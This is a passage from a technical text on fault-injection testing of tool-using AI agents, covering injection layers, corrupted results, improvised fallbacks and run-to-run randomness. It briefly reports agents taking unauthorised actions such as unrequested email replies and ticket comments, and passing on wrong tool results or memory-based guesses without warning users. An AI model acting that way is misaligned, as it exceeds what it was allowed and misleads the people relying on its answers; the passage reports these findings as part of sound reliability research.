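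A wrong result can bypass an agent's fallbacks in a similar way. Suppose the tracker returns a plausible but wrong date. The agent has no reason to look further, so it sends that date and the run fails. The formula from the worked example would rule out T as a cut because {O, B} is still intact, but the agent used that fallback only when the tracker was visibly down.

A support learned from an outage therefore doesn't justify skipping tests of wrong results. The tester should keep a separate formula for wrong results, starting again from the clean run, and try a wrong answer from O and from T. In the example, a single run with a wrong date from T would probably defeat the agent.

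For distributed systems, Alvaro and Tymon conjecture that testers can find most fault-tolerance bugs by injecting only delays where components meet. They would leave error messages and corrupted responses to unit tests, which check one piece of code in isolation. Injecting only delays would keep the formula small, but the conjecture is less convincing for agents. An agent's reaction to a corrupted result depends on the model and on everything in its context, so a unit test has no separate piece of code to check.

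### The assumption behind all the pruning

The search in the example skipped seven of the ten fault sets within its budget by relying on the assumption that adding faults never helps the agent. Larraz and Tinelli call this assumption monotonicity and describe it as common in safety analysis. It means that if the agent fails under a fault set F, it also fails under every set that contains F. Equivalently, if it succeeds under a fault set, it also succeeds when some of those faults are removed.

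The formula has this assumption built in, because without NOT it cannot express a fault that helps the agent. The tester relies on the assumption whenever it uses a confirmed failure to rule out larger fault sets. If {O, T, W} defeats the agent, the tester does not need to try breaking the mailbox as well.

A success can also rule out fault sets that the tester never tried. The tester skipped breaking O and B together because the agent had already succeeded using only the warehouse page, with O and T down. This assumes that the agent would have succeeded with B down too, since it did not rely on B in that run, and that repairing T would not make things worse. Monotonicity justifies only the second assumption, while the first depends on the support being accurate.

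For a program with fixed fallbacks, both steps are often reasonable. But an agent might behave differently if T were working, for example by guessing a tracking number and reporting the date of someone else's parcel. It would then fail with O and B down but succeed with T down as well. A tester can check for this by running the agent a few times under fault sets that the formula ruled out. In this example, {O, B} and {T, B} are the obvious ones, because the agent has used the warehouse page only once, and under different faults.

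## Injecting the chosen faults into an agent's run

The solver outputs just the names of the tools that should fail, such as {O, T} for the order database and the parcel tracker. To run the experiment, the tester has to make only those tools fail, without changing the agent or damaging the real tools.

### A layer between the agent and its tools

An agent reaches its tools only through requests and replies, so the tester can put a small program between the agent and its tools. The program receives each tool call, passes it on or blocks it, and controls the reply the agent gets. *AgentCheck* works this way, as did the interceptors that Zhang and colleagues used to build AgentChaosBench.

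Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, describe a layer called MCP-Injector. It serves tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent connects to it as if it were the tool server, and the real server receives calls from it as if it were the agent. Each call passes through four stages:

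1. **Observe.** The layer reads the tool's name, the arguments and the context.
2. **Decide.** It picks a fault, or none, from a configured profile. The random choices start from a fixed seed, so the same sequence of calls meets the same faults.
3. **Act.** It delays the call, leaves it hanging, returns an error without contacting the tool, or forwards the call and alters the real result.
4. **Record.** It logs what it did.

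The tester also sets how long a fault lasts. A permanent fault affects every later matching call, a transient fault affects one call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. The duration has to match what the variable in the formula represents. If O means that the database is down for the whole run, the fault must be permanent, and if O<sub>1</sub> means that the first call fails, the fault must be transient. MCP-Injector draws its faults at random from the profile, and LDFI would use the solver's fault set instead.

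### Marking the fault in the trace

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* introduced the tool llmmas-otel in August 2026. The tool injects faults and records them in the same trace that a tester would use to reconstruct lineage. It builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans, each of which covers one operation, such as a tool call, and has named attributes.

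A developer marks the places in the existing code where an agent starts a step, calls a tool, calls the model or sends a message to another agent. At each of these places, llmmas-otel opens a span and checks a list of rules. If a rule matches, it applies the fault. It offers four faults for tool calls:

| Fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| `delay` | The call pauses before it completes |
| `timeout` | The call raises a timeout error |
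| `not_installed` | The call raises a "tool not found" error |
| `malformed_response` | The call returns deliberately garbled output |

The software can also simulate model faults, such as a rate limit or a network error, and can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents.

The span for a faulty call keeps its normal place in the trace and gains attributes that record that llmmas-otel injected a fault, the fault's type and the rule that caused it. To break the tracker in the delivery-date example, the tester would write a rule that raises a timeout at every call to T. The trace would then show a marked span for T, followed by the agent's calls to the order database and the mailbox. The tester needs the marking to tell an injected timeout from a real one, because a real outage in the same run would make the fault set larger than the solver intended.

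The published tests of llmmas-otel inject only delays, and none into a tool call. On 30 programming tasks, with five runs per condition, a one-second delay lengthened a simple two-agent workflow by about 1.05 seconds when it hit a model call and 1.3 seconds when it hit a message between the agents. The same delays lengthened runs of ChatDev, a larger system of cooperating agents that write software, by 48 and 59 seconds on average, though the medians were only 14 and 7 seconds. The developers attribute ChatDev's larger slowdown to the delay cascading through later steps, but they don't report how much its running time varies without a fault, so part of the slowdown may be chance. Users of llmmas-otel have to compare the normal and faulty traces themselves.

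### Removing a route and corrupting it

Timeouts, outages and missing tools remove one of the agent's routes. LDFI was designed for faults of this kind, and Molly represents each one as a deletion from a table. The agent gets an error or no answer, which gives it a reason to try another route.

A corrupting fault leaves the route apparently working but adds a false record without deleting any. For example, the tracker might return another parcel's delivery date, or yesterday's estimate from an outdated cache. The formula assumes that the outcome appears whenever one support is intact, which fails here because the intact route delivers a wrong date.

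Wrong results therefore need the separate formula, which starts again from the clean run. Let T\* mean that the tracker returns a wrong date, and O\* that the order database returns a wrong tracking number. The clean run relied on both tools, so the first clause is (O\* OR T\*). The formula gains another clause only when the agent gets the date right despite a wrong result, for example by noticing that an email from the courier contradicts the tracker.

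The two formulas also interact. In the clean run, the agent ignored the dispatch date in the order database, so a wrong date would have done no harm. With the tracker down, the agent added three days to that date, so an error in it would have reached the customer. An outage of T together with a wrong dispatch date in O is thus a cut that neither formula would propose alone. To find such cuts, the tester has to go through the lineage of every successful run, including those with outages, and pair each value the agent relied on with the outages in that run. The variable must also name the value, because "O returns something wrong" covers both harmless and fatal errors.

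Corrupting faults can also break monotonicity, the assumption that adding faults never helps the agent. If the tracker would return a wrong date, a tracker outage saves the run because the agent falls back to O and B. So a tester who has confirmed that T\* defeats the agent can't conclude that every fault set containing T\* does.

### Would delays be enough?

Alvaro and Tymon conjecture that delays alone expose most fault-tolerance bugs. If they are right, testers of distributed systems can ignore most of these complications. They reason that a tester doesn't need to reproduce every cause of failure, because the test is of the calling program's failure-handling code, which can receive only an error message, a corrupted reply or a delay, possibly an endless one. Delays are the hardest of these to test, so the code that handles them seldom runs, and the caller can't distinguish a late reply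 from one that will never come. Alvaro and Tymon present no measurements to support the conjecture.

Delays affect agents differently from such programs. A language model reads a tool's reply only after the surrounding software has received it, so a reply that took 15 seconds looks the same to the model as an immediate one, unless the software adds timestamps or reports a timeout. A delay therefore mainly tests the software's timeout setting. It tests the model only through the resulting error message, which the tester could inject directly.

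Delays also can't reproduce wrong content, which is a common type of failure in bug reports. Iannillo and colleagues used a language model to classify problem reports from 1,774 public collections of MCP tool code, and took their fault profile from 13,824 reported failures. About 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing replies. These are shares of reports, not of failures in operation, and they warn that public reports over-represent faults that persist and are easy to reproduce.

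### Loud and quiet failures

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared the two kinds of fault directly on 24 tasks, sampled from the 312 of 400 candidates that met the study's requirements. The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose tools are small programs with stored data, covering areas such as travel booking, share trading and vehicle control. A typical task has five user messages.

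An injection layer applied at most one fault per trial. It waited until the step whose number was half the count of user messages, which is step 2 for a task with five messages, and then hit the first eligible call. Faults therefore came early, at a median of step 3, while the reference solutions had a median of seven calls. There were four types of fault:

- **Timeout.** The call returns a timeout error.
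- **Missing tool.** The layer reports a tool as unavailable.
- **Schema drift.** The call fails with an "unknown argument" error, as if someone had renamed a parameter.
- **Silent corruption.** The call succeeds but returns a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that is off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing.

The trials used six models in three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Each model attempted each task twice under each fault and twice without a fault. With an extra round for the Claude pair, there were 1,920 trials.

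A language model judged whether the agent noticed a problem by reading the call, its result and the agent's next message, without knowing whether a fault was present. Its judgments matched a person's in 86% of 92 trials. A run counted as recovered if the stored data ended up exactly as it had when the agent's model did the same task without a fault. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so the baseline for the recovery figures is 63.3%, not 100%.

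| Condition | Fault fired | Trials analysed | Agent noticed a problem | Recovered | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 384 | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 99% | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 71% | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Schema drift | 74% | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Silent corruption | 97% | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

The agent treated 26.8% of fault-free calls as a problem even though they had worked, based on 306 of the 384 trials.

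Agents noticed each of the three faults that return an error about 91% of the time, although each calls for a different response. They noticed silent corruption far less often. Timeouts and corruption occurred at the same typical point in the run, so timing doesn't explain the difference in how often agents noticed them. A tester who injected only delays that end in timeouts would have seen only one of the faults that agents notice most often.

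Adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check each result didn't help. Only the Claude pair received this line, and its agents noticed corruption in 60.6% of trials without it and 59.6% with it. The thinking models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-thinking counterparts, with no reliable difference in recovery.

The recovery column seems to support the opposite conclusion, since only the missing tool clearly lowered it. But recovery is measured from stored data, and a wrong value that the agent only reads may change its reply to the user without changing any record. In the delivery-date example, the agent would pass on the tracker's wrong date, change no database and count as recovered. A success check based on the reply would count the same run as a failure.

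It is also unclear whether the missing-tool figure measures a single lost call or an outage, a difference that matters for LDFI. Kraishan says each fault fires once and later calls behave normally, but also calls a missing tool the one fault that no retry can undo.

### Faults that never fire

Two of the four faults fired in only 71% and 74% of their trials. A timeout or a corrupted value can be applied to whatever tool the agent calls next, but the missing-tool and schema-drift faults each target a particular tool. Kraishan picked that tool from the benchmark's reference solution, and the agent often didn't call it at the right time or at all. Kraishan excluded the trials in which the fault never fired, leaving 1,694 of 1,920.

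LDFI targets particular tools, so it will often set a fault on a tool that the agent never calls, which tests nothing. Suppose the tester sets the order database to fail, but the agent starts with the warehouse page and finds the date there. The run passes, but it provides no evidence about what the agent does when the database fails. The run does show that {W} is a support, so the tester can add that clause, but should repeat the experiment until the fault fires.

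Counting runs in which no fault fired as survivals makes an agent look more robust than it is. Iannillo and colleagues ran agents 450 times with MCP-Injector's fault profile switched on, and no fault fired in 55 of those runs. The average task score fell by 60% compared with fault-free runs when those 55 were included, and by 67% when they were excluded. In 17 of the 55, the agent had called no tool, yet the language model that graded the answers judged that they fulfilled the task.

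When a set contains several faults, the tester should credit the result only to the faults that fired. If the tester breaks O and T but the agent gives up after O fails, without trying T, the run is evidence only about {O}. The exception is a fault the agent can see without making a call. Deleting a tool from the list in the agent's instructions may change the agent's plan from the first step, whereas a "tool not found" error has no effect until the agent calls the tool.

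### What the agent had seen when it went wrong

When a corrupting fault fires and the run fails, the agent may have seen evidence that the result was wrong and ignored it, or it may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He et al., October 2026) measures the difference using four faults in simulated shops and airlines: an earlier return date on a reservation, a wrong payment type, a wrong option on an ordered item, and a reservation change that the tool confirms but never makes. It includes a case only if an agent could have found contradicting evidence through its normal tools before using the false fact.

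Across five agent configurations and 1,191 runs, researchers located two moments in each trace, when the contradicting evidence arrived and when the agent first used the affected fact. These moments can occur in a different order in two runs with the same fault and the same false statement to the customer. For example, one agent reads the unchanged reservation before claiming that it changed the flight, while another reads it only afterwards.

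The main analysis of the reservation fault covers 141 runs, and the agent relied on the false confirmation in 101 of them. In 57 of those 101 runs the agent never saw the contradicting record, in 27 it saw the record too late, and in 17 it saw the record in time. Only those 17 runs are evidence that agents trusted the confirmation despite evidence against it.

DeepSeek-v4-pro never saw the record in its 30 runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna read it before using the fact in all 29 of its runs. Small changes to the interface also mattered. When He et al. removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back, the number that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 of 115 to all 115.

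In another comparison, they altered the authoritative record to agree with the false confirmation. Reliance rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56, and for the wrong item option from 22 of 25 to all 25. In LDFI's terms, the record that exposes a wrong result is a fallback, and corrupting both the result and the record is the larger cut. The trace shows which record to corrupt next, provided the tester notes when the agent read it.

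He et al. recommend working out the timing separately for each run, because 11 of 89 repeated combinations of case and agent changed category from one run to the next. They also recommend reporting how many runs support each claim. They treat avoiding an error, correcting it later and repairing its effects as separate achievements, since an agent may withdraw a false statement but leave a wrong booking in place. Software can't yet reliably replace reading the traces, since the best automated method they tested on all four faults found the exact step at which the agent first relied on the false fact in about half of the cases.

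### Actions that may already have happened

The delivery-date agent only reads information, so repeating a call does no harm. Repeating a call can do harm when the tool sends a payment or books a flight. If an agent requests a refund and the reply never arrives, the timeout looks the same whether or not the refund went through.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes the three ways to act on such an unknown outcome, and each can go wrong. Repeating the request may pay the customer twice, assuming success may leave the customer unpaid, and cancelling the refund may reverse a payment that never took place. In an ordinary database the participants eventually settle a doubtful transaction, but an outside tool may offer no way to find out whether the call took effect. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools in the official MCP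 registry and found that the standard labels give only coarse hints about how a call behaves, so a tester can't rely on them to learn whether a retry is safe.

Xu's study of November 2026 tested safeguards for software that loses track of an action. The full configuration records each action before starting it and gives it a stable identifier, which the receiving system uses to reject repeats. After a crash, it queries the receiving system for the action's outcome, a step called reconciliation. Xu compared it with three simpler configurations in 200 trials that involved a crash after the action or a repeated request. The full configuration never repeated an effect, while each simpler one did so in 117 of the 200 trials.

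In a follow-up experiment with lost or delayed replies, adding an alert or updating a ticket produced a repeated effect in every trial of the simpler configurations. Moving a case from one state to another never did, because the receiving system rejected a second move once the case had left its starting state.

With reconciliation switched off and the other safeguards in place, no effect occurred twice, but the software could not determine the outcome in any of 100 crashes that followed an action. The full configuration resolved all 100, though it ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest configuration. When Xu made it fail to write its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

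Because Xu replayed 96 model responses recorded before the fault trials, the results apply only to the software around an agent. A live model might look up the refund before retrying, or request a slightly different amount, which the software could mistake for a new action. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Xu built both the safeguards and the system that received the actions.

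For LDFI, the injection layer has to distinguish a lost request from a lost reply. MCP-Injector's silent drop doesn't forward the call, so the action never happens and a retry is the right response. To simulate a lost reply, the layer must forward the call, let the tool act, and then discard the reply.

A lost request and a lost reply also need separate variables. Suppose the tester first loses a refund request, and the agent tries again and succeeds. The formula now treats the retry as a fallback. If one variable covers every timeout of the first refund call, the solver will propose that timeout again only in combination with a fault in the second call. It will then miss the case where only the first reply is lost. In that case the first refund has already gone through, so the retry pays the customer twice, and a single fault defeats the goal of exactly one refund. The success check must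 count the refunds, since a check for at least one would pass this run and record the retry as a support.

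## Fallbacks that the agent invents during the run

The injection layer can break any tool the solver selects, but it can't control what the agent tries next. A conventional program has a limited number of fallbacks, so a search that keeps disabling them eventually runs out. Netflix's route around the EC_MAP_LT cache didn't appear in normal traces, but an engineer had written it, and someone with enough time could have found it in the code.

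An agent improvises many of its fallbacks during the run rather than following programmed ones. When the parcel tracker is down, the delivery-date agent might search the web for the courier's public tracking page, or write a script that estimates the date from past orders. It might ask the customer to read out the confirmation email, or search the calendar for a delivery slot that the courier may have booked there. A tester can't find these routes by reading the agent's code, because the code is mostly a loop that calls a model.

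### What "no cut within the budget" means for an agent

The delivery-date search ended when no two faults could cut all four known routes. For Molly's deterministic programs, that result is a guarantee, because the program takes an intact route every time. For an agent, it means only that every permitted fault set leaves intact some route that the agent has used at least once. The agent opened the warehouse page (W) when the order database (O) and the tracker (T) were down, but no code ensures that it will do so when the tracker and the mailbox (B) are down.

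A confirmed failure also doesn't prove that the same faults will defeat the agent every time. If the agent fails with O, T and W down, it found no other route in that run, but it might ask the customer for help in the next one.

The solver can miss a genuine cut when the recorded routes include one that the agent won't use again, and improvised fallbacks are especially likely not to be reused. In the airline tests by He and colleagues, for example, many agents could have opened the record that contradicted a false confirmation, but never did.

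### How often agents find a route that exists

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, measured this with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. For each task, they first drew a graph of tool calls and listed every valid path through it. A language model then turned the graph into a user's request. ToolMaze therefore starts with a full list of supports, which someone testing a working agent never has.

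A quarter of the tasks have only one path. Another quarter include a step that several tools can perform, and another offer alternative routes of several tools each. The last quarter combine these patterns. Each task runs once without a fault and once under each of four kinds of fault, giving 2,000 cases. The fault produces either an error or a plausible wrong result, and affects either one call or the rest of the run.

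ToolMaze breaks at most one tool in each group of alternatives, so a valid route always remains in tasks that have alternatives. In tasks with a single path, the right response to a lasting fault is to stop and report the problem.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models. Among runs in which the fault occurred, they counted a recovery if the agent successfully retried, switched to another route, or rightly stopped. The table gives the average recovery rates when the prompt warned agents that tools might fail.

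| What the tool returned | Fault affects one call | Fault lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An error | 81% | 38% |
| A plausible wrong result | about 28% | about 18% |

Lasting errors are the most relevant to LDFI, where a variable such as O usually stands for an outage that lasts the whole run. Agents recovered from these errors only 38% of the time, although three quarters of the tasks had another route. An intact support is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed.

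The warning in the prompt told agents to check whether results made sense and mentioned that different combinations of tools might do the same job. Averaged over the four kinds of fault, it raised the share of tasks completed from 26% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and from 22% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tester who changes an agent's prompt may therefore change its fallbacks, and should repeat the search.

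Larger models recovered slightly better. Among the six open-weight models, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in completing fault-free tasks and 4.9 points in recovery. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task completion. The estimate is rough because it comes from only six models, which differ in more than size.

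Iannillo and colleagues found no detectable benefit from size when they compared two models from one family, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. They ran each model on 25 tasks in three agent frameworks (software that runs the agent's loop), three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. With the fault profile on, the larger model did not keep a detectably larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one (p = 0.96), though the confidence interval allowed a modest effect in either direction.

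That study is a poor test of replanning, however. Its injector chose a fault at the agent's first tool call, and more than nine in ten of these faults were permanent, affecting every later call to any tool. Most agents that switched tools would therefore have met the same fault again. In LDFI's terms, the runs with permanent faults began with a cut of every tool, so even a larger model had no working route to find.

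The frameworks did affect what agents tried. The framework from the benchmark MCP-Bench asks the model for a new list of calls each round, and agents using it switched to a different tool after 68% of faults. With LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, agents switched after 33% of faults and more often stopped calling tools. Since the models were the same, a tester should treat the framework as part of the agent, along with the prompt.

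### Answers that need no tool

When every tool fails, the model may still answer from memory or guess. Suppose all four tools in the delivery-date example are down and the agent replies with a plausible date. If the shop always delivers within five days, a blind guess is right, and passes the success check, about one time in five.

If the agent guesses the right answer even once without help from any tool, that answer's support is the empty set. The matching clause is an OR with no terms, which is always false, and a single false clause makes the whole formula unsatisfiable. The solver would then report that no fault set can defeat the agent.

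In other tasks, memory is a dependable fallback. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) first tested 14 models without tools. On average, the models correctly answered 54.7% of 418 factual questions and 85.3% of 300 arithmetic problems. For many of these items, no fault in a search engine or code executor would stop the agent from succeeding.

Agents also take this route when their tools are working. In one run by Iannillo and colleagues, an agent did a set of unit conversions from memory without calling a tool. The model that graded its answer gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its choice of tools. Iannillo and colleagues found 27 answers of this general kind, plausible but without evidence from tools, in 450 runs with the fault profile on and 21 in the 450 matching runs without faults.

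Memory is a better fallback for some tasks than for others. With faults, scores fell by 19% for unit conversion and by 97% for a task about current trends in video games.

Before starting the search, a tester can check whether the agent can answer from its own knowledge by removing every tool and running the task a few times. Yang and colleagues counted an item as one the model could answer alone if at least two of three attempts without a tool were right, and the same rule would work here. If the agent succeeds without tools, the tester can choose a task whose answer the model can't know, or require the answer to match a value that a tool returned during the run. ToolMaze's prompts forbid agents to substitute their own knowledge for a tool's result, but agents may disobey, so the tester still has to check the trace.

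### Faults that help

Suppose the order database holds a delivery date that the shop entered when the customer placed the order, and the parcel is now running two days late. An agent that finds this date will report it and fail. If the database is down, the agent gets the tracking number from the mailbox, queries the tracker and gives the right date, so the run succeeds because of the outage.

This causes two problems for LDFI. The run without faults fails, so the tester has no successful run to start from. If the tester starts from the run with the outage instead, the formula gains the clause (B OR T), which represents the mailbox and the tracker as a working route whenever both are up, but the agent uses that route only when the database is down.

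An outdated date in the database can also make the earlier search miss a failure. The tester skipped {T, B} because the warehouse page was still intact. With the tracker and the mailbox down, however, the agent might find the old date in the database and have no reason to open the page. {T, B} would then defeat the agent. If the database were broken too, the agent would go to the page and find the right date. This would violate the monotonicity that the pruning relies on.

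Yang and colleagues show how easily a bad tool result can displace a good answer. They substituted plausible but wrong content for the relevant content returned by three tools: a web search, a code executor, and a sub-agent, which is a second model that summarised documents for the first. They measured how often the wrong content reached the final answer, both overall and on items the model had answered correctly without the tool.

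| Tool | Right without the tool | Used the wrong result | Used it on items that the model had got right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II when given altered search results. In a smaller web search test of four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the wrong result still replaced 33% to 40% of the answers the models had got right on their own.

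For those items, a tool outage would probably have helped. This is an inference from comparison runs in which the agent never had the tool, and an agent that gets an error might behave differently.

Larger models were not consistently better here either. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model adopted wrong summaries from the sub-agent much less often than the smaller one (28.6% against 54.9%), but adopted wrong results from the code executor slightly more often (58.0% against 54.6%). Telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the average adoption rate across six models from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code executor and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search.

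### Error messages that suggest the next step

The text of an injected error can create a fallback. If the tracker's error reads only "service unavailable", the agent may try again or give up. If the error also includes "see the warehouse page for current dates", the agent will probably open that page, and the tester will record {W} as a support that the agent might never have found otherwise.

Even a bare status code can change what an agent does next. In *C-World* (2026), an agent searching for flights got a 404 error ("not found") from its tool and switched to a flight search on another server. Another agent, searching legislation, got a 503 error ("service unavailable") and retried the same tool with a narrower request.

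Agents can also misread an error. When tools in the MCP study kept denying access, some agents assumed they had formatted the request incorrectly and resent it with small changes. Iannillo and colleagues found no case in the reasoning they examined where the model correctly worked out whether a fault was permanent.

The definition of a fault should therefore include the wording of its error message. A tester should copy the real tool's message, because a more helpful one would make the agent look more resilient than it is. To measure the wording's effect, the tester can run the same task and fault with and without the hint. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) uses a similar paired design on 80 ToolMaze tasks, running each with and without advice to the agent about a silent failure.

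### Fallbacks that give a weaker result

The support {O, B} in the delivery-date search relied on an estimate. The agent had added three days to the dispatch date, and the customer could not tell that the delivery date was estimated. The same method might give a wrong date for a parcel the warehouse sent just before a holiday.

The search changes if the tester makes the success check stricter, requiring either that the date come from a source that states it or that the reply call it an estimate. The run with the tracker down, which had revealed a fallback, now counts as a failure caused by a single fault. The warehouse page was working and had the exact date, but the agent settled for the estimate without checking that page.

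Agents seldom volunteer such warnings. In tests by Yang and colleagues, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the final answers that used a wrong search or code result. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong result from the code executor, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning between 88% and 96% of the time, and the correct value between 64% and 73% of the time, but still put the wrong figure in the answer. These were wrong results from tools, not estimates by the agent, but the customer would have the same trouble telling that the answer was doubtful.

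A scoring rule can also penalise honesty. One agent in the MCP study told the user that it couldn't search for nearby places and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero on every measure. A single pass mark counts both an honest refusal and an invented date as failures, although the invented date could do the customer more harm. Testers can distinguish the two by using one formula for "the customer gets a correct date" and another for "the customer gets no false statement".

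An agent can also improvise a route that goes beyond what it was authorised to do. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports unrequested email replies and ticket comments. The success check must therefore also test whether the route was allowed.

### Why the search can still work

An agent can invent endless fallbacks, but they all depend on a limited set of resources. Every script it writes needs the code executor, and every web page it visits needs network access. If each variable in the formula stands for a resource instead of a single fallback, a few variables can cover all the fallbacks.

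The length of that list has a mathematical limit. A support that contains a smaller support adds nothing to the formula, so the solver needs only the minimal ones. With n resources, there are at most as many minimal supports as ways to choose half of the resources (rounding down if n is odd), which is 6 for four resources, 20 for six and 924 for twelve. Agents are unlikely to come near these limits, because they would need to combine resources in every possible way.

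In the delivery-date example, the agent can find few new fallbacks among the four tools. The warehouse page is a support on its own, and so is every pair of the other three tools. Any new minimal support within the four tools must therefore be a single tool (O, T or B) or the empty set, where the agent answers from memory or guesses. Any other new minimal support would have to include a resource beyond these four tools, such as web search or a message to the customer.

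A tester can list those resources from the agent's permissions, which cover the websites it can reach, the files it can open and the people it can contact. Running the agent in a closed test environment makes the list complete, but the results then apply only to agents with the same permissions. Broad variables also miss the effects of narrower faults. For example, cutting off the whole network shows whether the agent can work offline, but not what it does when one website is down.

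Some resources have no substitute. For example, only the payment system can issue a refund, so an agent that loses access to it can't invent a fallback. Cheng and colleagues found that removing the critical tools made nearly all of the tasks they checked impossible. The share would probably be lower for an agent with a web browser and a code executor, though a browser may help very little when a task depends on one private record.

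An agent may also have few usual fallbacks. With the fault profile on, the median run in the MCP study had only two tool calls, so most agents explored little before answering or giving up. Both models in that study are small by current standards, and more capable agents may persist longer and try more unusual routes.

A tester can measure whether the agent is still inventing fallbacks by counting the new supports found per additional run. Suppose the tester breaks the order database, repeats the task until the agent has succeeded 30 times, and works out the support for each success. The agent used {B, T} 21 times, {W} 7 times, and two other supports once each. A standard estimate devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good divides the number of supports seen exactly once by the number of successes. Here that gives 2/30, or about a 7% chance that the next success will reveal a new support. If the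 figure approaches zero as the runs accumulate, the tester has probably seen nearly all the supports the agent uses under that fault. If it stays high, the formula will always be missing some of them.

The estimate applies to one fault set at a time, because each new fault may prompt new improvisation. For the search as a whole, the tester can track the share of cuts that the agent survives. Each success under a cut reveals a new support. A survival rate that falls as the cuts grow larger would be evidence that the agent is running out of fallbacks. The delivery-date example showed no sign of this. The agent survived all three cuts that the tester tried, and the search stopped because no cut was left within the budget. Zhu and colleagues and Iannillo and colleagues report how often agents recover, but not how many different routes they take, so their results don't settle whether agents run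 out of fallbacks in practice.

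## When the same faults give different results

In the delivery-date search, the tester broke the order database (O) and the parcel tracker (T), and the agent found the right date on the warehouse page (W). After this single run, the tester added the clause (W) to the formula, so the solver could no longer propose {O, T}.

Lineage-driven fault injection (LDFI) is sound only if the agent would do the same thing every time under the same faults. Alvaro and Tymon named this assumption as a shortcoming of LDFI and left a probabilistic version to future work.

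### Why the same agent takes different routes

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing at random among the most likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely one, but the output of hosted models still varies, partly because servers process requests in batches and the rounding errors depend on the batch.

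Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two agent frameworks on 500 programming tasks, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at each model's recommended temperature, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst attempts in each set of ten differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation.

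Two of the runs at temperature 0 show how a small difference grows. Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens in both, then "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Tools are another source of variation. The tracker's reply changes as the parcel moves, and if a run alters a database, the next run starts with the altered data unless the tester resets the database.

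The order of calls also varies, even when the tools respond consistently. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request. Over ten runs per task, the models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that the agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

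If the agent makes its calls in a different order, it may meet a different fault or none at all. For example, if it opens the warehouse page first, it never finds out that the database is down. Fixing the injector's random seed does not solve this because, as Iannillo and colleagues note, the same seed gives the same faults only if the agent makes the same calls.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. If so, the redundancy that helps an agent survive faults also makes its behaviour harder to predict.

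Benchmark averages can hide this variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 over three complete reruns, but LDFI studies one task at a time. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt, but only 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts. The two figures would be equal if the same tasks succeeded every time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes three runs of one model on the same long office task. One run earned no points and another stalled partway through.

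### Cuts with a success rate

Let p(F) be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds under the fault set F. F is a cut at level d if p(F) ≤ d. For a deterministic program, p(F) is either 0 or 1, so every level below 1 gives the same cuts. Netflix's 75 percent rule roughly corresponds to d = 0.25.

Suppose the agent opens the warehouse page in 60% of runs with O and T down, and fails in the rest. Then {O, T} is a cut at level 0.6 or above, but not at 0.5. A shop that wants the right date more than nine times in ten, even with two tools down, would set d at 0.9 and treat {O, T} as a weakness. The tester would report {O, T} and add the clause (NOT O OR NOT T), as for any confirmed failure, instead of (W).

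The level d must be below the agent's success rate without faults, which is rarely 100%. If the agent gives the right date in 85% of normal runs, then at d = 0.9 even the empty fault set is a cut. The tester should then lower d or measure the drop from p(∅) to p(F).

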